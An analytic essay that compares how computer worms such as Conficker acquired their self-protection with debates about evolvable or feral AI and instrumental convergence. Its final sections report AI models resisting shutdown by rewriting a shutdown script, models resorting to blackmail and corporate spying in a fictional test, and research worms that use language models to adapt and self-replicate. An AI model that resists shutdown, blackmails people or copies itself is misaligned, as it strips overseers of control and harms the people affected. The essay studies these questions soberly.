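Whether selection can improve such a program depends on inheritance. Breeders use a simple equation for this:

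$$R=h^{2}S$$

S is the difference between a trait's average among the individuals that reproduce and its average in the whole population, h² is the proportion of that difference that passes to their offspring, and R is the resulting change in the average in the next generation. If h² is zero, even very strong selection leaves the average unchanged.

Suppose a scanner recognises 90% of the forms that a virus can take. All the copies that survive a scan have forms the scanner misses. If their offspring each take a new form at random, the scanner will recognise 90% of them too. If half of the offspring keep their parent's form instead, the scanner will recognise only 45%. The virus would then do better by changing less often, at least until the scanner's makers updated it to recognise the surviving forms. Changing less often would preserve forms that the scanner misses, but it would not give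 the virus a new way of hiding.

Boudry and Friederich list "most computer viruses" among marginal cases of natural selection because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* similarly describes the viruses of the 1980s as programs that copied themselves without evolving. Polymorphic viruses do have plenty of variation, but a copy with a form that happens to help it survive doesn't pass that form on.

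The parasite that causes sleeping sickness uses the same defence. It keeps switching its protein coat, so the immune system meets coats it has not learned to attack. An observer who saw only the changing coats could not tell that selection produced the parasite's switching mechanism while a programmer produced the virus's. Whether polymorphism was designed or selected therefore depends on how the mechanism behind it arose, and in every virus discussed here a programmer very probably wrote that mechanism.

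### The debate about breeding and feral AI

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have been debating the same distinction in AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread more widely than others. Hendrycks expects this to favour "selfish" systems, which spread their own information at the expense of others, with or without any intention.

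In one example, one AI is easy to switch off, while another is so tightly built into an organisation's daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to be running later. Hendrycks contrasts this "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence because it does not require an agent that reasons about its own survival. Self-preservation is not guaranteed, however, because an AI might spread its information more effectively by sacrificing itself for similar AIs, as a worker bee does for its hive.

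Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection. He argues that people who choose among AIs in a competitive market mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competitive pressure. Some philosophers of biology also reject a sharp division. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of natural selection. Botnets give Hendrycks's argument some support. Operators can choose to leave out the code for removing rivals, but they may then lose infected devices to operators who include it, so most of the botnets that last will have that code.

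Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including a dog breeder's. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, and breeders have often reversed it. They produced docile dogs by killing or refusing to breed those that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and could develop AI weapons. Competition can also favour safety, as it did when airlines competed for passengers.

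A clever AI might pretend to be docile to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where selfishness came from. This is a good reply about intentional pretence, but programs can also evade a test without intentions. The programs in Ofria's Avida experiment passed a test by behaving differently in it, without motives or any understanding of the test. Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that those programs were already partly feral, because they were copying themselves and nobody was choosing which ones to copy.

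Boudry and Friederich say that AIs copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, would be feral and could start to evolve if they had a source of variation. Conficker was feral in this sense from its first day, because nobody approved each new infection, but people wrote its new defences. Whether people control a program's reproduction therefore doesn't determine where its traits came from. Boudry and Friederich consider how selection is guided more important than how variation is directed. That seems right for predicting which traits will spread, but the origin of a particular defence depends more on who or what made the change.

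In 2026 the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published a more cautionary paper, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. *Evolvable AI* calls for reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control.

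They also doubt that dogs and crops are a reassuring precedent for AI. Farmers chose animals for their coats or milk, which didn't affect whether people could control them, but developers choose AIs for cognitive ability, which may affect control. Many different people also select AIs once they are available. A company may want a docile system, a platform one that holds users' attention, and a criminal one that can attack.

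In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that selection is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes led to many kinds of dog. Boudry also disputed the PNAS paper's example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite themselves to become better programmers. Müller and colleagues had described it as edging closer to an ecosystem, but people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents produce offspring. Boudry also published a shorter comment in PNAS, and Quillette presented the argument to general readers in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

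Breeders with different aims may still share a preference, which weakens the argument from many breeders. Dog owners disagreed about coats and sizes, but few wanted a dog that would bite them. Malware authors wanted to send spam, rob bank accounts or damage centrifuges, and nearly all of them wanted their programs to be hard to remove. Self-protection became common even though malware had many authors. Most people who buy AI presumably want to be able to switch it off, which supports Boudry's conclusion about ordinary products, but that support depends on what buyers want, not on how many there are.

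Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a very complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry pointed out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders had always worked this way, knowing nothing of genetics. But breeders could tolerate rare failures because one bad dog does limited harm, so the precedent answers only part of the objection.

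Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mainly about how close an uncontrolled ecosystem is. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls.

### Whether attempts at eradication breed resistance

Müller and colleagues make one argument that bears directly on worms. They warn, in a passage Boudry quotes, that an imperfect attempt to contain an evolving organism selects for the ability to get round it, as widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AIs very hard to eliminate. Hendrycks likewise expects AIs to evolve ways around people's best efforts.

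The warning applies only to something that is evolving, and Conficker barely was. Defenders used imperfect measures against it for more than a decade, and infections declined with no sign of growing resistance. If each of N copies has a chance μ of carrying a working, resistant change, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-\mu)^{N}\approx 1-e^{-N\mu}$$

If one bacterium in a hundred million has a resistance mutation, a population of a billion will almost certainly include a resistant one. Under the earlier illustrative figures, there is only a one in a thousand chance that 100 million copies of a worm like Conficker would include a resistant copy.

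When malware becomes resistant, it is usually because its authors have responded to defenses. Killing every bacterium in a patient ends the infection, but deleting every copy of a worm leaves its source code on the author's computer. If scanners catch every copy of a version on its first day, that version leaves no descendants for selection to act on, but the author can still read the antivirus company's report and fix the weakness.

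Farmers sometimes try to slow resistance by containing pests instead of trying to eradicate them. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* notes a widespread belief in agriculture, based on decades of experience, that this keeps chemicals effective for longer. The surviving ordinary pests compete with any resistant ones. Leaving some machines infected could similarly slow resistance in an evolving worm, because a resistant copy can't use an infected machine that shuts out rivals. But this would have been a poor strategy against Conficker, because resistant copies were unlikely to arise by accident and the controllers could use every machine that defenders left infected.

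Boudry calls computer viruses "the closest analogue to feral AIs" and takes comfort that decades of conflict with them have produced no true catastrophe. That record is less comforting if people wrote nearly all the improvements. It suggests that defenders can usually keep up with human programmers, who need days or months to write a new version, but it is much weaker evidence that they could keep up with programs that improve themselves.

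### When a language model writes the changes

In November 2025, Google's security researchers described experimental malware designed to have a commercial language model rewrite its code to evade antivirus products. Other malware found that year used a language model to write commands while running on a victim's machine.

This kind of rewriting resembles polymorphism, but a random routine can only disguise a program, whereas a model can be told what the change should achieve and can alter how the program works. Many of the model's versions would also run. Suppose a program makes 10,000 copies and has a model rewrite each one. If half of the new versions work and one in a hundred of those spreads better, there would be 50 improved versions, compared with an expected one-thousandth of a version in the earlier example of 100 million nearly exact copies. These improvements could accumulate if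 each copy rewrote the version it came from, but they would be lost if every copy started again from the original text, as in an ordinary polymorphic virus.

A program that depends on a company's model stops adapting when the company cuts off its access. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a research worm without this weakness. The worm used a model that anyone can download and ran it on the machines it had taken over. It spread through a test network of Windows, Linux and smaller connected devices by working out a separate approach to each target. Refusals and usage limits on commercial AI services would not affect such a worm, and each new infection would cost the attacker nothing extra.

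According to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, the researchers kept the worm in an isolated virtual environment. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not work directly on the study, told the magazine that earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions, while this one "can learn". A separate study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), showed that several models could copy themselves to a vulnerable server and that the copies could do the same.

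The research worm can change its approach between one machine and the next even if no copy has ever outcompeted another, so this kind of learning differs from natural selection. Conficker used the same routine on every machine and needed a new version to change its approach. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts among existing variants of a model or agent; Lamarckian evolution, in which later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned; and agent-directed evolution, in which the AI itself controls where to search for improvements. A worm that passed on what it had learned about one network to its next copy would be Lamarckian.

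*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, still treats people as the main source of danger. It considers worms that destroy or lock up data, and estimates the risk from how many people could build one, how many would be willing to release it and how much damage it would do. The hardest step is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm spread without any action by the victim. In April 2017 a group leaked NSA tools that exploited flaws of this kind. Within two months other people had used them in the worms WannaCry, which caused roughly $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion.

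Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such tools within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the figures are rough. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative.

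The report also makes the history of worms look less reassuring than Boudry suggests, because the damage was limited partly by one author's mistake and another's restraint. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit its damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion of damage.

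To identify what is adapting, it helps to imagine removing the author, the model or the differences in copying success, and to ask whether the new trait would still have appeared.

| | What makes the changes | Whether copies inherit them | What is adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conficker, from A to C** | Its authors | Yes | The authors |
| **Malware copied from surviving versions** | Many authors | Yes | The authors, with some help from selection |
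| **Polymorphic viruses** | A random routine | They inherit the routine but not the form | The author of the routine |
| **Malware rewritten by a model** | A language model, at the author's request | Only if each copy builds on the last | Mainly the model, towards the author's aim |
| **The 2026 research worm** | A language model, for each target | It can adapt even if they do not | The model, towards the researchers' aim |

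Selection, rather than the model, could determine which traits spread if the model made mistakes that left the worm working. Suppose a saboteur gives a worm a limit like Stuxnet's cap on infections from each USB drive, and a model rewriting the worm leaves the cap out of one copy in a thousand. In the earlier example, capped copies tripled in each round and uncapped copies increased tenfold. The uncapped copies would outnumber the others by the sixth round, even though removing the cap was not part of the saboteur's instructions or the model's goal. In an ordinary worm, such an error would be rare and would usually break the program. A model that writes fluent code could make working copies with this error often enough for selection to act on them.

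Nobody has reported such selection outside a laboratory. Müller and colleagues, who are among the most worried participants in the debate, write in their reply that self-replication by current AI systems is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

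## Whether malware shows that self-protection can arise without agents

Some writers cite worms as a warning that AI could be hard to switch off. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Conficker and Stuxnet among programs that kept spreading after people unplugged infected machines, and says of malware, "It adapts and it persists." Hurst (2025) cites the Morris worm of 1988 and Stuxnet as early examples of simple autonomous code that caused widespread disruption, and compares them with recent AI incidents.

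Both writers are describing what malware does once it is running. Neither claims that its defences arose without a designer. Hendrycks does make a claim of that kind about AI, but bases it on natural selection and not on worms. Somebody could combine the two ideas into a more ambitious argument. None of these writers makes it, so the following is a reconstruction:

1. Worms such as Conficker protect themselves. They block updates, disable or evade antivirus programs and resist takedown.
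2. A running worm has no goals.
3. Worms with no connection to one another have the same defences.
4. Therefore, mindless systems converge on self-protection without any agent choosing it.
5. Therefore, an AI could come to protect itself without having goals.

The claim about convergence doesn't follow from the premises. Like worms, door locks have no goals, and the locks on unrelated houses are much alike, but locksmiths chose how they work. The argument also needs the premise that nobody chose the worms' defences.

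### Operation and origin

The argument also mixes two conclusions that need different evidence. One is that a program can resist removal without having a mind, and the other is that this resistance arose without any agent choosing it.

| Premise | Does the claim about operation need it? | Does the claim about origin need it? | Evidence from Conficker and Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worms protect themselves** | Yes | Yes | Supports it |
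| **Running worms have no goals** | Yes | Yes, because otherwise the worm might have chosen its own defences | Supports it |
| **Nobody else chose the defences** | No | Yes | Defeats it |
| **Unrelated worms have the same defences** | No | Only to show convergence | Weak support, because Conficker mostly disables security software and Stuxnet mostly hides from it |

Conficker alone shows that self-protection can operate without an agent. Variant B locks its own file and blocks lookups of security websites, yet nothing in the program represents a threat or a wish to survive. Neither Conficker nor Stuxnet shows that self-protection can arise without agents, because programmers added Conficker's defences in response to events and Stuxnet's developers fitted its defences to particular antivirus products.

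A worm does have a goal in a loose sense. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry accepts that it can be useful to describe a chess program as wanting to win, because this helps predict its moves. Conficker can be described as wanting to stay on the machine in the same sense. If that counts as a goal, the premise that running worms have no goals is false, and the argument can't show that self-protection occurs without goals. The premise is true only if having a goal requires something more, such as being able to find a new method when the old one fails, which Conficker couldn't do. According to Hypponen, when F-Secure told people to use a different web address, the worm didn't block it until somebody changed its blocklist.

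A mindless defence works only against threats that its makers or past selection have prepared it for. The evidence from Conficker supports only the second half of "It adapts and it persists". The worm persisted for more than a decade after its controllers left, but nobody has recorded it adapting in that time.

A commenter on the forum post points out that a typical computer virus is a few megabytes at most, whereas the full version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 is 400 gigabytes. Copying that much data at 100 megabits a second would take about nine hours, so defenders would have a much better chance of noticing it. But smaller models exist, and the research worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 ran one on the machines it had taken over.

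Long before Conficker, Dawkins (1991) wrote in *Viruses of the Mind* that computer viruses "don't strictly evolve", because programmers invent them and modify them much as car designers modify last year's model. He added that this origin might make little difference to how well they perform, since natural selection and human designers would both make them better at concealment.

Somebody cleaning an infected computer can ignore where a worm's defences came from. Their origin matters more for predicting whether the worm will keep changing, because a worm that depends on programmers for new defences may stop changing when they stop working on it, as Conficker apparently did.

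### Attempts to rescue the claim about origin

Someone who accepts the argument could reply that programmers only supply variation, and that the real design comes from some versions lasting while others don't. Plato and the Nerd's *Top-Down Intelligent Design* offers some support for this view of software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had contrasted evolution with "top-down intelligent design", using the example of a lift-control program in which an engineer has planned every response. *Top-Down Intelligent Design* objects that a lift controller is unusually simple, and that it is hard to name anyone who designed Wikipedia or a banking system in this way.

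But software can lack an overall designer even though somebody designed every part. Thousands of programmers may have worked on a bank's system over forty years without any of them understanding the whole, but one of them still wrote the part that checks passwords for that purpose. Conficker, unlike the bank's system, was also small enough for one team to know all of it. Variant B blocked security websites from the day of its release because its programmers had written it to, and it would have done so even if every variant had spread equally well.

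A programmer can reject a bad idea by imagining how an antivirus company would respond, before any copy of the worm encounters that company's product. Comparing options by their imagined results is a large part of choosing, and programmers can do it even if their ideas are themselves a kind of blind variation, as their use of trial and error might suggest.

The worms' authors lost control of them after release, but this doesn't show that the worms' defences arose without a designer. A landmine can kill somebody decades after the army that laid it has disbanded, yet someone still designed its trigger. Stuxnet's expiry date even suggests that its makers had planned for losing control. The loss of control would support the claim that self-protection can arise without agents only if the worms had then developed defences of their own, and there is no record of that.

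A critic could instead treat the author and the worm as one agent, just as a hand has no goals but belongs to a person who does. The premise that running worms have no goals would then be true but irrelevant. This is a reasonable description of Conficker while its controllers were updating it, but not of the later Conficker, which went on blocking security updates when nobody was directing it. The objection therefore does not refute the claim that self-protection can operate without an agent either. Conficker still does not support the claim that self-protection can originate without an agent, because its defences date from when people were in charge.

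The claim about origin is easiest to defend with examples from biology rather than malware. Hendrycks points to eyes, teeth and camouflage, which evolved independently in different branches of life. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, describes bacteria that live in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium releases a little of a signalling protein and has a detector that responds only to a high concentration of it. The protein drifts away in open water but builds up inside the squid, where the bacteria are crowded together, and they glow when their detectors respond. The light hides the squid's outline from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria.

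In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2015), Dennett calls natural selection an "automatic reason finder" that has no mind and no reasons of its own. There is a reason for luminescent bacteria to stay dark in open water, where a glow would expose them to predators, but nobody had that reason in mind. Conficker's developers, by contrast, had a reason for making it block security websites.

Biology therefore shows that self-protection can arise without agents. Tierra and Avida show the same on a smaller scale, and malware adds nothing to the proof. Extending this conclusion from bacteria to AI is harder. Freestone argues that self-perpetuation has to come before any other goal, because whatever fails to persist disappears, and admits that this is a tautology. Hendrycks similarly writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to spread.

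But a program can also last because people look after it. Suppose that each month users delete 10% of the copies of an obliging AI and 5% of the copies of a stubborn one. They like the obliging AI better, so they also add 20% more copies of it each month, compared with 10% for the stubborn one. The obliging AI then grows by 10% a month and the stubborn one by 5%. If both start with the same number of copies, the obliging AI will be about three times as common after two years, even though users delete it at twice the rate. Worms can't spread this way because almost nobody wants to keep one.

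### What thieves, spies and saboteurs have in common

The history of malware is better evidence for instrumental convergence, which concerns agents that have goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that, in a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents that don't value their own survival for its own sake would value it as a way of achieving their final goals. The people who write malware are agents with different final goals, and many of them protect their programs.

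Strictly speaking, a worm's designers are protecting a tool and not themselves. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, lists four sub-goals that the researcher Steve Omohundro expected of any efficient goal-directed system: improving its efficiency, preventing changes to its goal, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Infected machines are a resource for a thief or a saboteur, and blocking antivirus updates helps the attacker keep them. Conficker's signature check resembles preventing changes to a goal, because it stops anyone else from giving the botnet a new purpose.

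MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists about 130 programs, groups and campaigns that have interfered with security measures. They include Conficker, the bank-theft program Carberp, the ransomware Ryuk, the spying group Turla, and Meteor, which wipes computers and tries to uninstall Kaspersky's antivirus product. Dark Reading's *TDL4 Botnet Now Even Harder To Kill* reports that the criminals behind TDL4, a botnet that delivered spam and fake antivirus programs, updated it to avoid detection and make it harder to remove.

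Vandals also hid their programs. Dawkins describes early viruses that displayed jokes or protests about telephone charges, or quietly altered figures in spreadsheets. He traces the well-known tricks of virus design to the need to evade detection while the virus spreads.

MITRE's list makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is. The category is broad, and the entry for Stuxnet concerns a change to file permissions, not an attack on an antivirus program. The list also leaves out attackers who didn't interfere with security measures, so it can't show how common such attackers are. Spafford wrote in 1994 that many newly discovered viruses still did little except copy themselves.

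The similarity also depends on how closely the defences are compared. Kaspersky classifies malware's defences partly by how specialised they are, from disrupting a single antivirus product to hiding from everything. Two malware authors can choose different techniques and still share the aim of keeping control of infected machines. Instrumental convergence predicts shared aims of this kind, whether or not the techniques match.

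It also predicts that authors will give up a defence, or even a copy of the program, when they don't need it for their goal. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Discovery*, a program called Epic looks for anti-malware services and shuts down if it finds any. Like Stuxnet's makers, its authors apparently preferred losing a machine to being discovered. Mirai, whose targets seldom run antivirus programs, has no defence against them. Authors who added defences only out of habit would be less likely to fit them to their aims.

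### Whether copying weakens the case

Malware authors copy one another a great deal, so their agreement may be less impressive than it looks. Suppose somebody surveyed n malware families to find out how many authors protect their programs, and copying had produced a correlation of ρ between any two authors' choices. The survey would be about as informative as one of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

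independent families. If n is 131 and ρ is only 0.1, the answer is about nine. Some of MITRE's entries plainly aren't independent, such as versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the LockBit ransomware.

Copying undermines agentless convergence more than instrumental convergence, because instrumental convergence requires only that agents with different goals find the same means worth adopting. Similarly, millions of people may own a make of lock that was invented only once, but each purchase is still evidence that the buyer wants to keep people out.

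Agrius, a group known for wiping its victims' data, and Play, a ransomware group, both used GMER to shut down security software. Neither group invented GMER, which is a publicly available tool for finding and removing hidden malware. But each group, or somebody whose example it followed, had to realise that the tool could be used this way.

People who buy botnet code and never look inside it haven't chosen its defences. Changes to copied code, such as Duqu's longer list of antivirus products and probably Amnesia's check for simulated computers, are better evidence of a choice. They show that malware writers with different aims have valued the same kinds of defence, but they don't show how often this happens.

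Malware authors also have a narrow range of aims. Nearly everyone who releases malware wants to use or damage other people's computers, and people without such aims have no reason to write it. The common use of self-protection in malware therefore can't show that almost any goal would lead to it.

### Defenders and sceptics of instrumental convergence

*Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the thesis to superintelligent AI. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel. An AI would likewise want to survive, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it would be unlikely to achieve its goals otherwise. Malware writers are a reasonable human example. Nobody has an instinct to protect a worm, so malware writers' efforts to protect one are better explained by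 what they wanted it for.

Conficker's controllers also seem to have abandoned the worm when it became too risky to use. This supports the sceptics, because a means is worth protecting only while it serves the end. *The Veto Variable* describes the philosopher Gallow's objection that randomly selected desires would only make particular choices more likely, not guarantee them. The paper accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive isn't enough to make a prediction without also knowing its strength.

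Boudry is more sceptical, arguing in Quillette that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, while instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The Human Progress essay adds that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to win. Developers could give an AI conditional goals, which apply only while it is running and are always subject to new instructions. A comment in the Human Progress newsletter gives the example of an intelligent drone whose task is to find its target and blow itself up.

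The drone doesn't have survival as a goal, but it still has to reach the target. If it were capable enough, it would have a reason to avoid being shot down or switched off on the way. Similarly, programs that wipe computers may need a machine for only a short time, but some still interfere with its security software. A goal with an end point limits how long self-protection is useful but doesn't make it useless. Stuxnet's expiry date is a better example for Boudry, because the worm's makers wrote in a limit and nothing in the worm worked against it.

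### What follows for AI

People may deliberately build self-protection into AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions two groups who might: people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and well-intentioned people who want to interact with something more human-like. Malware suggests a more ordinary motive, which is to keep using an AI for a purpose that other people want to stop. Worms support this prediction better than they support any other prediction about AI, because it requires no assumptions about what AI systems want. Boudry likewise attributes the harm from AIs that criminals breed to the criminals' intentions.

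Training might also produce self-protection that nobody asked for. Chin describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research gave AI models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply. It still did so in seven of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. A limit given to a model as an instruction is evidently less reliable than one written into a worm's code.

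Training doesn't fit neatly under either design or natural selection. In reinforcement learning, developers decide what to reward, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The algorithm estimates which changes will raise the score instead of making them blindly, and copies of the model needn't compete to reproduce. But developers don't choose every behaviour that earns the reward. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI agents that OpenAI trained to play hide and seek, which learned to use the objects around them as tools.

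Palisade suggested that resistance to shutdown might have a similar origin. Training on maths and coding mainly rewards correct answers, so it may encourage a model to get round obstacles, including instructions. Boudry thinks models are instead continuing a story in a way they learned from human writing, but still regards "emulated" self-preservation as a real danger because its effects could be indistinguishable from those of the genuine kind. Similarly, Müller and colleagues think deception would give AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training.

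Either origin would affect how to interpret similar behaviour in different models. Chin describes an Anthropic test of 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. Most resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers had removed less harmful options. Chin argues that such findings should be taken seriously partly because three research groups independently reached similar results. That agreement makes it less likely that one group's method produced the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour arose independently in each model. AI companies train their models on much of the same human writing, so the models may have acquired the behaviour from a shared source, just as Mirai's descendants all inherited code that removes rival malware.

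A model that resisted shutdown by imitating fictional characters might cause real trouble without having any goal of its own. Conficker supports this claim about how self-protection operates, but studying the worm can't reveal where the model's behaviour came from. AI developers can investigate that more directly than analysts could investigate a worm, because they can keep intermediate versions of a model and repeat its training with one thing changed. They could, for example, leave out stories about machines that fight to survive, or change which answers earn a reward, and see whether the resistance disappears.

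Anthropic has tried adding text instead. Chin reports that training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. This suggests that stories can influence the behaviour, but it doesn't show that other stories caused it, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.
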